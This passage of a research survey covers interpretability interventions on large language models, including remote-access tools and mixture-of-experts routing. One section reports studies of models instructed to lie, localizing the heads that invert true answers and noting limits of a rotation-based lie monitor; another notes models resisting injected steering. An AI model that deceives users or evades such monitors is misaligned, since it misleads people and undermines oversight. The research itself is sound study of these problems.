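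Removing layers one at a time and then as a group would show whether they are redundant with one another. If they are, removing the group has a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects. The pruned Llama 2 70B's accuracy stayed flat, but this can't settle the question, because accuracy only measures whether the right answer still ranks first.

The skip experiments are some evidence against strong compensation in the second half of the model, since later layers respond little to a skip there. But the relative change measures a layer's whole contribution, and compensation may involve only a small part of it. If a contribution has length 10, with 1 unit pushing down the answer's logit, halving that push changes the contribution by only 5%. The late MLPs in Chinchilla 7B compensated this way, by pushing the answer's logit down less.

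Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly changes the outputs of later layers, but the size of that change doesn't show whether it repairs the loss or spreads the damage. Patching the entire residual stream, as the belief study did, largely avoids this problem because it replaces the sum of all contributions up to that layer, whichever layers they came from.

Some layers depend on particular earlier ones. Csordás and colleagues looked for these dependencies by removing one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer, a test much like path patching between whole layers. In Llama 3.1 70B, a few pairs of layers showed larger effects than the rest, and the two layers in a pair were not always close together. Some pairs acted across tokens, as induction heads do. The 8B and 405B models also had such pairs.

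The earlier layer of such a pair can have a large total effect even if its direct effect is small, as with Chinchilla's head L24 H18. Redundancy is therefore a poor default explanation for every small effect in a 70B model. The strong pairs are only a starting point for finding circuits, because the test doesn't show which heads or MLPs are involved.

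## Can interventions change whether a large model lies, or what it reports about itself?

In most of the experiments so far, the model answered correctly until someone altered its activations. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) instead told LLaMA-2-70b-chat, the conversational version of Llama 2 70B, to answer true-false questions wrongly, then looked for activations that would make it answer correctly again. "Lying" here means only that the model follows an instruction to give false answers.

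### How to make a 70B model lie reliably

The team used simple statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements, and kept only those that the smaller LLaMA-2-7b-chat judged correctly with a probability above 85%. A wrong answer from the 70B model was therefore unlikely to be due to a lack of knowledge.

Each prompt had a system prompt (an opening instruction that sets the model's role), a question about the statement, and the first words of the model's reply. One system prompt described a deceitful AI that always gives the wrong answer. The team then compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so an accuracy near zero means the model has identified the correct answer and output the opposite.

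When the reply had no fixed opening, the model seemed to favour "False", because it often wrote a few filler words before "True". Starting the reply with "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely" largely solved this. Accuracy then often exceeded 95% with honest prompts and fell below 5% with the best lying prompts. The same prompts worked poorly on the 7B and 13B chat models.

### Forty-six heads that restore honest answers

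Campbell and colleagues first trained linear probes on each attention head's output at the last token to distinguish true statements from false ones. In the early and middle layers, some probes trained on honest runs were about 90% accurate on lying runs. After about layer 23 of 80, many probes' accuracy fell to as low as 10%, meaning they usually labeled true statements false and false ones true. The team suggests that the lying model estimates whether the statement is true and then inverts the result around layers 19–23.

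The team tested these layers causally by copying attention head outputs from honest runs into lying runs at the last 25 tokens, five neighbouring layers at a time. Copying the outputs of layers 19–23 raised accuracy in the lying runs from 2% to 63%.

Those five layers contain 320 heads. The team patched all but one of them, leaving out a different head each time, and measured accuracy on 50 science statements. Accuracy fell when any one of 46 heads was left out. These make up 0.9% of all the heads in the model. Patching only these 46 gave 83% accuracy on the full set of science statements, compared with 64% for all 320, perhaps because some of the others make the honest answer less likely. Other heads may also contribute, because the search could miss heads that duplicate each other, where leaving out only one would not change accuracy.

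The table shows accuracy before and after the team patched the 46 heads, which it had chosen using only the first prompt and the science topic.

| Topic | Deceitful AI | "In a lying manner" | "In an inaccurate manner" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 4% → 83% | 3% → 98% | 3% → 44% |
| Cities | 5% → 69% | 3% → 99% | 5% → 53% |
| Companies | 3% → 72% | 1% → 98% | 3% → 30% |
| Animals | 5% → 64% | 6% → 94% | 7% → 39% |
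| Inventions | 20% → 40% | 8% → 89% | 12% → 35% |
| Elements | 15% → 46% | 19% → 91% | 30% → 36% |

The heads aren't specific to one prompt, because they worked best on a prompt that wasn't used to choose them and that started the reply with different words. But the results vary widely. An accuracy near 50% means the patch stopped the model from inverting the truth but didn't make it answer correctly. The weak results on elements are partly due to the task, since the honest prompt used for the first and third columns scored only 65% there.

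Patching in the other direction had less consistent effects. Copying the heads' outputs from a run with the first lying prompt into an honest run lowered accuracy on science from 96% to 20%. With a prompt that asked for "deceptive" answers, accuracy fell only to 71%, and on companies it barely changed.

### Does the patch carry honesty or an answer?

The probes used only the last token, but patching the 46 heads at that token raised accuracy on science to only 9%. Patching the last five tokens gave 35%, the last 15 gave 70%, and the last 25 gave 83%. The inversion visible at the last token therefore also depends on information spread over earlier tokens. Campbell and colleagues also found that attention layers 45–75 account for most of the attention layers' direct effect on the logits, so the 46 heads must act mainly through later components, as Chinchilla's L24 H18 does.

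It is still unclear what these heads pass on. The team says the inverted signal could represent the truth of the statement, the intention to lie, or just the word the model is about to output. The patches can't separate these if the honest run concerns the same statement, because that run already contains the correct answer. A better test, similar to the "beer" test in the belief study, would patch the heads from an honest run on a false statement into a lying run on a true one. The model should answer "True" if the heads carry an instruction to be honest, but still answer "False" if they carry a copied answer.

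### The same inversion in an 8B model

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found a similar inversion in much smaller models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer, they subtracted the average residual stream for false statements from the average for true ones, once under an honest prompt and once under a lying prompt. The two directions were nearly parallel at first, began to separate around layer 9 of 32, became perpendicular in the middle layers and ended up almost opposite. The team calls this change rotation, and it appeared across a wide range of the 156 lying prompts they tried.

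They then patched average attention head outputs from lying runs into honest runs. The heads with the largest effects were in layers 13–15, and a handful of them produced most of the change in the answers. Patching more of these heads also made the direction rotate further. The team concludes that the rotation and the false answers share some cause, but does not conclude that one produces the other.

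The inversion starts a little over a quarter of the way through both models. The important heads are at less similar depths, 24–29% in the 70B model and 41–47% in the 8B model, although the two teams searched for them in different ways. Llama 3.1 8B can lie on request, so the older 7B and 13B models' failure to do so probably has more to do with their training or the prompts than with size alone.

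Rotation isn't specific to lying either. It also appeared when the model had to say whether a plant was on the left or right from the viewpoint of someone sitting across the table. A monitor that treated rotation as a sign of dishonesty would therefore raise false alarms.

### Concept injection

Other experiments alter a model's activations and then ask the model whether it notices anything. The usual method, concept injection, adds a vector that represents a concept to the residual stream:

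h_new = h + α × v,

where h is the original vector at one layer, v is the concept vector and α is the strength. To get v for "bread", a researcher can record the model's activation on "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average activation for the same request about other words.

Unlike activation patching, which replaces an activation, injection adds to it at a strength the researcher chooses. An injection that is too weak may have no visible effect, and one that is too strong makes the model write nonsense. The result is a written reply that someone has to judge, rather than a change in a logit as in patching. The advantage is that the researcher knows what was added and can check the model's report against it.

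Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, applied this method to Anthropic's Claude models. The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and will do so on half of the trials, then asks whether it detects one and what it is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues through the reply. A reply counts as a success only if it

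- says that there is an injected thought,
- names the right concept,
- reports the detection before mentioning the concept, and
- is coherent.

The third condition excludes cases where the model could have noticed the concept by reading its own reply. In one such case, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote the word "amphitheaters" out of context, and only then reported an injection.

Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with 50 concepts when the injection used the best layer (about two-thirds of the way through the model) and strength. The released Claude models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the same vectors before unrelated questions whose answer was "no" didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result.

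The vector may also just make the model more likely to talk about bread, with the claim to detect a thought serving as a way to bring it up. To test this, Lindsey told the model to name any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The success rate in 50 trials was 18%, about the same as before. But a correct reply verifies only the detection and the name of the concept. The experiment doesn't confirm the model's additional claims, such as that the thought "feels" intrusive.

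### No success in 400 trials on Llama 3.1 405B

In 2026, an independent researcher tried to replicate this on Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, using the concepts "love" and "all caps". They injected each concept at layer 84 of 126, about the same relative depth as in Claude, and at five strengths from 5 to 18. They used two versions of the prompt and ran 20 trials for each combination of concept, strength and version, or 400 in total. They also ran 40 control trials without an injection for each version.

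No reply met all four conditions, and no control trial produced a false alarm. At strengths below about 11, the text was coherent but the concept didn't appear. At higher strengths, the model named the concept but its text became incoherent. The researcher also found nothing when testing layers 70, 90 and 100 or using finer steps in strength, and tentatively concluded that the ability comes from Anthropic's particular training at the scale of its largest models.

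Bad luck on individual trials is unlikely to explain the result. If every trial had a 20% chance of success, the chance that all 40 trials at one strength with one prompt version would fail is about 1 in 7,500. The choice of concepts is a more serious weakness. If the model could detect one concept in five and never the others, two randomly chosen concepts would both fail 64% of the time. But these two weren't especially difficult for Claude. "All caps" is one of Lindsey's own examples of success, and Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns. The researcher also ran the model at reduced numerical precision, which could have disturbed the injected signal.

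### A larger study finds detection at earlier layers

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into the same Llama model and Qwen3-235B at layers 20–90. Llama reported noticing an injection most often at layer 30 (31.7% of coherent replies) and least often at layer 70 (4.3%). It raised no false alarms in 50 control trials.

This makes the layer the most likely reason for the failed replication. The 400-trial attempt copied the best relative depth from Claude and tested no layer below 70, which is past the middle of the model, so it missed the region where detection works best. The difference in judging also matters. Lederman and Mahowald counted only coherent replies, and Llama named the right concept in at most 12.9% of them. They told their judge, Claude 3 Haiku, to be very lenient, so that "hamburger" could count for "food",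 and they did not require detection to come before naming the concept. Their result shows that Llama 405B can report an injection, but not that it meets Lindsey's conditions as often as Claude Opus does.

### Noticing something without knowing what

When the models claimed to detect a thought but named the wrong concept, Llama said "apple" 21% of the time and Qwen 75% of the time. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whereas they should resemble the injected concept if the models could partly read it. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the models detect something unusual but can't identify it. Correct names may arise later because the injection makes the model more likely to write the concept's name.

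Two further tests on Qwen fit this explanation. When the injection stopped at the end of the question, detection stayed about the same at most layers, but the model mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers. Correct names for the concept also came later in the reply than wrong ones, by roughly 30 words at one of the layers tested.

A third test, run on both models, replaced the "Ok." in the model's first turn with the concept's name. In Llama, this raised detection by up to 7.8 percentage points and correct naming by up to 9.3, compared with 11.4 and 17.7 in Qwen. The evidence that detection and naming are separate abilities is therefore weaker for Llama.

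Some claims of detection may not reflect the injection. At many layers, a model under injection was about as likely to say "yes" when asked whether a different model had received a thought as when asked about itself, though it had no way of knowing about the other model. Under one setting, Qwen said in 16% of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald therefore rely on layers where claims about the model itself are clearly more frequent than such false ones. They found some, but the results evidently depend heavily on how the question is phrased.

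### Is size or training responsible?

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a model much smaller than Llama 405B can carry a sign of the injection. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model it studied normally denied any injection, but applying the unembedding to the model's inner layers revealed a clear signal, which weakened in the last few layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the share of injections the model reported rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Llama 405B shows a similar pattern. Even when it denied an injection, the odds of "yes" over "no" in its middle layers were often at least ten times those in control runs, before later layers suppressed the difference.

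Training after the initial text-prediction stage seems to matter more than size. The base Claude models that Lindsey tested, which lack this later training, claimed to detect an injected concept about as often when nothing had been injected as when something had. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, reports that the detection circuit in open models is absent from their base versions. It also finds that naming the concept depends largely on separate mechanisms in later layers, which is consistent with how Llama and Qwen behave.

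These results don't isolate the effect of what Anthropic does differently. The comparison with Llama 405B can't separate the effects of size, training and architecture, because the models differ in all three and Anthropic doesn't disclose its models' sizes. Among the Claude models other than Opus 4 and 4.1, success was not closely related to general ability.

### "Wait, that's not right"

Some models stop and correct themselves during an injection without being asked about it. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, measured this in Llama 3.3 70B and four smaller models. They gave each model 38 requests for explanations while adding an unrelated direction to its residual stream at every token of the reply. The directions came from sparse autoencoders, networks that describe an activation as a combination of a few entries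 (latents) from a large learned dictionary.

In one case, the 70B model was asked to explain how to calculate probability, and the latent concerned body positions. The model wrote about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

Such recoveries are rare. The 70B model restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies, and the new attempt was better in about half of these cases, or 3.8% of the total. The rate was below 1% in Llama 3.1 8B and in the Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials.

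McKenzie and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of size, architecture and training. They also injected at different depths, 41% of the way through the 70B model and 48–62% of the way through the others. They counted only explicit restarts, so a smaller model that drifted back to the topic without comment would score zero.

### What happens when 26 latents are removed

The team looked for latents involved in the correction by comparing replies paired with their own requests to replies paired with the wrong ones. They found 26 latents whose activity differed and set all of them to zero during steering.

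| Llama 3.3 70B under steering | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| No latents removed | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 selected latents removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |

Removing random latents with similar activity didn't lower the rate of successful recovery, which was 4.2%. On 20 new requests, removing the selected latents reduced it by 30–45% from a starting rate of 5.0%. The selected latents thus contribute to the behaviour, but most of it remains without them. About half were more active on off-topic text and half on on-topic text. The team therefore does not call them a monitoring circuit.

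The model may be reacting to what it has written. To test this, the team gave the off-topic beginnings of steered replies to the same model without steering. It restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% in the matched steered runs, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50%. Reading the text is therefore enough to trigger a correction, which is the kind of recovery that Lindsey's third condition excludes. Continued steering makes correction harder.

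The model's ability to stay on topic after the correction is harder to explain. For 447 successful recoveries, the team compared the text after the correction with text that the steered model wrote after a relevant passage of the same length. On a 100-point scale, the text after the correction scored 54.5, the text after the relevant passage scored 30.4, and steered text with no such passage scored 8.7. Having relevant text to continue from therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction or from some internal resistance to the injected direction. The comparison probably overstates this remainder, because the team selected the 447 replies for having improved but did not select the continuations that way.

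Prompting had a much larger effect than removing the latents. When the request also told the 70B model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. Training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but its corrections were no more likely to succeed. The same resistance could weaken the effect of directions that researchers inject to make a model behave more safely, because the model has no way to distinguish helpful injections from harmful ones.

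## What did remote access make possible, and which models are still out of reach?

Before a researcher can patch a model, its parameters must fit in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run it. Developers usually store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so Llama 3.1 70B takes up 140 GB and Llama 3.1 405B 810 GB.

| Parameters | Memory at two bytes each | Memory at one byte each | 80 GB GPUs needed at two bytes |
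|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 1 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 2 |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 405 GB | 11 |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 25 |

These are minimum figures, because activations need memory too. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider 70 billion parameters feasible for groups with high-end 80 GB GPUs and describe anything larger as a leap in complexity. Four cheaper 48 GB cards can also be enough for a 70B model, since they hold 192 GB in total. A 405B model at full precision needs more than the eight 80 GB cards that a large server typically holds. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, put the practical limit for most academics at about 100 billion parameters.

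Splitting a model over several GPUs also complicates the experiment. In tensor parallelism, a common method, every GPU holds a slice of each large matrix and the GPUs combine their partial results. If eight GPUs share Llama 3.1 70B, each might compute 8 of the 64 attention heads in a layer. Code that patches one head then has to make the change on the GPU that computes that head. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that two open-source libraries for steering models do not yet address such large deployments.

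Researchers can halve the memory a model needs by storing each parameter in 8 bits, which rounds the parameters more coarsely. The belief study ran Llama 3.1 405B at reduced precision. Its patched and unpatched runs used the same rounded model, so rounding alone can't explain the difference between them. But the result applies to the rounded model, and a small effect might differ in the original.

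*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) includes a control for a related problem. The responses it set out to explain came from a different serving system than the one used for steering, so the researchers added a run with a steering strength of zero to show how much the output changes without any intervention.

### Writing an experiment for someone else's computer

NNsight is a Python library for writing interventions, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service that runs them on large models. Together they let a researcher alter a model's activations without having a copy of its weights. Northeastern University developed NDIF with funding from the US National Science Foundation.

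Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example with Llama 3.1 8B and the text "The truth is the". The researcher opens a block of code for this text. One line in the block sets three neurons in the layer 16 MLP to 10 at the last token, and another marks the model's output for saving. After the block, the code prints the token with the highest logit. The edit inverts the meaning of the output, for example from "truth" to "lie".

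NNsight records the lines inside the block as operations to carry out when the model reaches the right layer, instead of running them immediately. This record is the intervention graph. The model's own computation is also a graph, in which values (such as a layer's output) feed operations (such as a matrix multiplication). A "getter" takes a value from the model into the experiment, and a "setter" puts a value from the experiment into the model. In the example, a setter inserts the neuron values and a getter reads the output. An activation patch uses a getter in one run and a setter in the other.

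The combined graph can't contain a loop. A researcher can't read layer 50 and use the result to alter layer 20 in the same run, because layer 50 depends on layer 20. This is why back-patching needs a second run.

To use NDIF instead of a local machine, the researcher adds the setting "remote=True". The experiment then goes through these steps:

1. NNsight converts the graph to a text format and sends it to NDIF.
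2. NDIF passes it to the first of the machines that share the requested model, which forwards it to the others.
3. Each machine receives the whole graph but handles only its own slice of the parameters.
4. The model processes the text, and the machines carry out the interventions along the way.
5. The first machine collects the results, and the researcher's computer downloads the values marked for saving.

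Many users can share one loaded model because an intervention affects only the request it belongs to and leaves the weights unchanged. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, instead lets researchers run arbitrary code on a hosted model. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, this makes sharing a model unsafe, so each Garçon user needs a separate copy.

The *nnsight* library has kept developing. Its PyPI page for version 0.8.4, from November 2026, shows how to process several prompts in one pass with separate instructions for each, and how to compute gradients with respect to internal values, which attribution patching requires.

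### How much time does sharing save?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with a cluster node of four H100 GPUs reserved for one user. They patched activations in OPT models of 125 million to 66 billion parameters, using a batch of 32 indirect-object sentences. On the reserved node, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. NDIF users hardly wait for loading because the service keeps models in memory. Communication with the service added a roughly constant delay to patching, but remote runs were faster for models of 3 billion parameters or more.

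Preloading helps most with short experiments. A researcher with a reserved node loads the model only once, so the loading time matters less over thousands of patches. The benchmark also compares NDIF with an academic cluster rather than rented machines, and its largest model has less than a sixth of the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B.

On a local node, patching Llama 3.1 8B took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds with NNsight and with three other libraries. The time saved in the remote test therefore comes from sharing a loaded model rather than from NNsight's code.

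Petals, an earlier system, distributes a model's layers over volunteers' computers. It was about as fast as NDIF for ordinary text processing but much slower for patching, because the researcher's computer has to download the hidden states at a layer, alter them and send them back. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 70B, whose residual stream has 8,192 numbers per token, the hidden states for 32 prompts of 20 tokens would be about 10 MB. At the test network's speed of 60 MB per second, sending them both ways would add roughly a third of a second to every patch. NDIF can make the change and compute the logit difference on the server, then return 32 numbers, one per prompt.

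### What have researchers done at 405 billion parameters?

In December 2024, NDIF invited researchers to apply for a pilot programme with free access to Llama 3.1 405B. The belief study's 405B experiments ran on this service. A 2026 poster abstract, *NDIF*, lists studies of theory of mind, multilingual concepts and how models process sentences among the service's results.

The interventions on the 405B model described so far all acted on whole layers or on the residual stream. None of them patched individual attention heads or MLPs, so no circuit like the one found in Chinchilla has been identified in the 405B model.

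Remote access solves the memory problem but doesn't reduce the number of runs a search needs. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with 128 attention heads each, or 16,128 heads. Patching each head at one position on 80 pairs of texts would take 1.29 million runs. Training a mask to find a subspace requires repeated forward and backward passes. The belief study lacked the compute for this at 405 billion parameters, although NNsight can express such training.

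The survey of 184 papers is the main evidence that researchers had neglected large models before the service existed. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took the papers from an existing review of the field, recorded the largest open model in each, and looked up its MMLU score. If a model had no score, they estimated one from its nearest neighbours. The finding that 60.6% of the papers studied models scoring below 40% therefore depends partly on estimates. Because they recorded only the largest model, a paper counts as studying a strong model even if just one of its experiments did.

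The survey can't show whether NDIF changed this, because it covers papers from before the service was widely available. NDIF reports more than 1,000 research citations and use at over 100 universities and laboratories. Those figures don't measure how many studies used a model too large for the researchers' own machines, and NNsight also runs locally on models as small as GPT-2. Repeating the survey with papers from 2025 and 2026 would be more informative.

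### Which models does the service host?

NDIF's *Get Started* page lists Llama 3.1 models of various sizes and DeepSeek-R1 models, which people can use for free with a personal key. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the publicly funded computers are for educational and research users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. NNsight doesn't have this restriction. A browser tool called Workbench lets people run experiments on the hosted models without writing code.

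According to a June 2026 copy of its home page, NDIF uses one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four A40 GPUs each. The page marks Llama 3.1 70B as "hot" and both Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 as "warm". Presumably a hot model is ready to use and a warm one has to load first. The eight H200s have 141 GB of memory each, or about 1,128 GB in total. Llama 3.1 405B at two bytes per parameter and DeepSeek-R1 at one byte would together need 1,481 GB, more than that machine has.

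A fixed list of models seriously limits some studies, such as comparisons of training stages, which require many copies of a model saved at different points in training. In autumn 2025, NDIF (2025) invited applications for a pilot in which users could swap such copies and other models in and out, and announced a plan to let users deploy any model from the Hugging Face library. NDIF has since offered deployment on demand, but a model still has to fit on the available machines. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter would need nearly twice the memory of the H200 machine.

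### Tools for trillion-parameter models

A group with its own cluster can study larger models. *vLLM-Lens* presents an add-on for vLLM, a widely used program for running language models quickly. The add-on can read the residual stream and add steering vectors to it while vLLM runs the model across several machines. The developers timed three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations, using machines with four H100 GPUs each.

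| Model | Parameters | GPUs | Minutes for the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 4 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | 3:22 |
| GLM-5 | 745 billion | 20 | 5:43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4:26 |

Kimi K2.5 would take up 2,000 GB at two bytes per parameter, more than 16 such GPUs hold, so the test must have used lower precision. The add-on's developers could not run the same test with NNsight's vLLM version on several machines because it ran out of memory even with small models and moderate numbers of samples.

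On a single GPU, their tool was 10.6 times as fast as that version of NNsight and 8.1 times as fast as the standard Hugging Face library at generating 1,000 replies while storing activations. The advantage over NNsight may not last. In a provisional test with an updated version of NNsight, the two were equally fast on one GPU, though NNsight took 1.9 times as long on four. The developers also tuned their tool on the cluster where they ran the comparison, and they did not test NDIF.

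These timings are for probes, which only read activations. The tool's built-in interventions act only on the residual stream, which would be enough for experiments like concept injection on a trillion-parameter model. Finding a circuit would require access to individual attention heads and MLPs. The developers say that users can add this access fairly easily, and that NNsight or TransformerLens may suit other kinds of experiment better.

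### What routing changes for patching

All four models in the table are mixtures of experts, like Mixtral. In each layer, a small component called the router chooses which of the alternative MLPs process a token. It gives every expert a score based on the token's hidden state h:

scores = W h.

The layer runs the k experts with the highest scores, turns those scores into weights with softmax, and returns the weighted sum of their outputs. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and runs 8 per token. It uses about 3 billion of its roughly 30 billion parameters for each token. Routing saves computation but little memory, because any expert may be needed for the next token.

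Researchers have intervened on a few mixture-of-experts models with more than 100 billion parameters. The study of facts in several languages restored hidden states in Mixtral 8x22B, and one of the concept-injection studies used Qwen3-235B. Both altered the residual stream, which works the same way in these models as in other transformers. *Mixture of Tunable Experts* (2025) instead changed which experts DeepSeek-R1 selected and reports corresponding changes in its behaviour, which suggests that small groups of experts partly encode certain traits.

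Tracing a computation through the experts is harder, partly because a patch can change which experts run later. Suppose a layer runs its eight highest-scoring experts, and the eighth scores 2.01 while the ninth scores 2.00. A patch that lowers the eighth's score by 0.02 and raises the ninth's by the same amount replaces one with the other, and the layer's output may jump. Attribution patching misses this switch because it estimates effects from the local slope. An exact patch includes the switch, but its total effect combines the change in the experts' input with the change in which experts run. Holding the choice of experts fixed separates the two effects.

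Lu and colleagues held routing fixed in their study of facts in Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral 8x7B. They defined the contribution of expert e on text x as

c_e(x) = layer output − layer output without e,

leaving the other experts' weights as they were. They then added the difference between the expert's contributions on the clean and corrupted runs,

δ_e = c_e(clean) − c_e(corrupted),

to the layer's output in the corrupted run. If the router didn't select the expert in the corrupted run, its contribution there is zero and the patch adds its whole clean contribution. In Qwen3, the output would then combine nine experts, which never happens in normal use. This is a milder version of the problem with corrupting a text by adding noise.

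In Qwen3, the selected expert carried information about particular facts. On average, patching it raised the right answer's lead over a wrong one by 0.463 logits when the patch came from the same fact, and lowered it by 0.032 when the patch came from a different one. But the right answer did not become the model's first choice in any of the 128 test cases. Patches at the last position also do not show what experts do at the subject of the sentence.

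There are too many possible groups of experts to test them all. Mixtral 8x7B activates 2 of 8 experts, which gives 28 possible pairs per layer. Qwen3 activates 8 of 128, which gives about 1.4 trillion possible sets per layer. Testing experts one at a time could miss many important effects, since Mixtral's effect depended on the pair rather than on one expert.

### Forcing a token onto chosen experts

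A researcher can also intervene on the router's scores. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) found which experts in each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B most often process tokens of a certain kind. They then raised those experts' scores while the model generated text. As a control, they raised the scores of random experts by the same amount.

A test of format used the colon, which can introduce a variable's type in Python code and separates hours from minutes in "10:30". Sending colons in code to the experts for clock times raised the share of digits in the characters the model wrote from 9% to 79%. With random experts, the share was 2%.

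Changing the topic worked much less well. Athmaram and colleagues used Chinese words to identify experts for religion, then raised those experts' scores while the model continued neutral English prompts. English religious words became 7.1 times as probable as with random experts, but their probability was still only 0.8%. With experts for money, words about money became 3.6 times as probable as with random experts, but their share of the written text stayed near 1%, no higher than with random experts.

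The difference probably arises because each digit makes further digits more likely. Raising the scores for only the first four tokens made 60% of the characters digits. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that topic words don't have this self-reinforcing effect, but they didn't test this directly. A routing experiment that measures only the next token could therefore greatly overstate an expert's influence on what the model writes.

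Raising an expert's score also increases its weight in the sum. The top expert normally has a weight of about 0.42, and the intervention raised this to about 0.96. When the researchers set the religion expert's weight to 0.42 instead, the probability of religious words was 3.45 times its normal level, but the increase was not statistically significant on a second list of religious words. A weight of 0.125, an equal share for each of eight experts, had no effect. Random experts didn't raise the probability at any weight, so the expert's identity matters. However, the size of the main result depends on an unusually large weight.

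*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) points out that forcing an expert to run is a stronger intervention than preventing it from running. If the router picks 8 of 128 experts, excluding one still leaves 127 to choose from, while forcing one in takes up one of the 8 places. An expert may therefore seem important when it is forced in and unimportant when it is excluded. *What Gets Activated* (2026) uses a gentler test that changes an expert's score by 1 and measures how far the output probabilities move. The experts that the router already favours dominate this measure, so it gives little information about the rest.

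It is doubtful that these results extend to the largest open models. Athmaram and colleagues found that steering towards religion raised the probability of religious words by a factor of 3.2 in Qwen1.5-MoE but had no effect in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They suspect that DeepSeek's shared experts, which process every token, leave no single expert with enough influence over a topic. DeepSeek-R1 also has a shared expert. But the four models they compared differ in many other ways, and none comes close to 100 billion parameters.

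### Closed models

NDIF gives no access to models whose developers keep the weights private, such as GPT-4 and Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this a key limitation. Bau argues that developers could allow outside experiments without releasing the weights. Most experiments need only small downloads, so a host could limit how much data leaves its servers. If all users together could download 1 GB a day, copying an 810 GB model would take more than two years, giving the host time to notice. But the limit would not stop a researcher from finding ways to make the model behave badly, and the developer would still decide who gets access.

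For now, most interventions on closed models come from the companies that own them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, made of units called features that tend to respond to recognisable concepts. An attribution graph shows, for a single prompt, which features influenced which others in producing the answer. The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers tested it by changing the corresponding activations in the original model.

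One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate fact, at least on this prompt. The same kind of swap would test the two-step account of factual questions in Llama 3 70B. The researchers report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

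The method also treats attention weights as given, so it can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why a head attended where it did. The Chinchilla study traced why the correct letter heads attend where they do, so the two methods cover different parts of a mechanism.

Anthropic doesn't disclose its models' sizes, so nobody outside the company can say whether to group the Dallas result with results from 7-billion-parameter models or 70-billion-parameter models. Even a published total would be ambiguous for a mixture-of-experts model. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, is a 30B model by memory but a 3B model by computation per token.

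Chinchilla is closed too, but Google DeepMind published its size, so its circuit can be compared with those in open models. Outsiders still can't repeat the work or run the missing tests on the circuit's 45 components because they don't have the model's weights.
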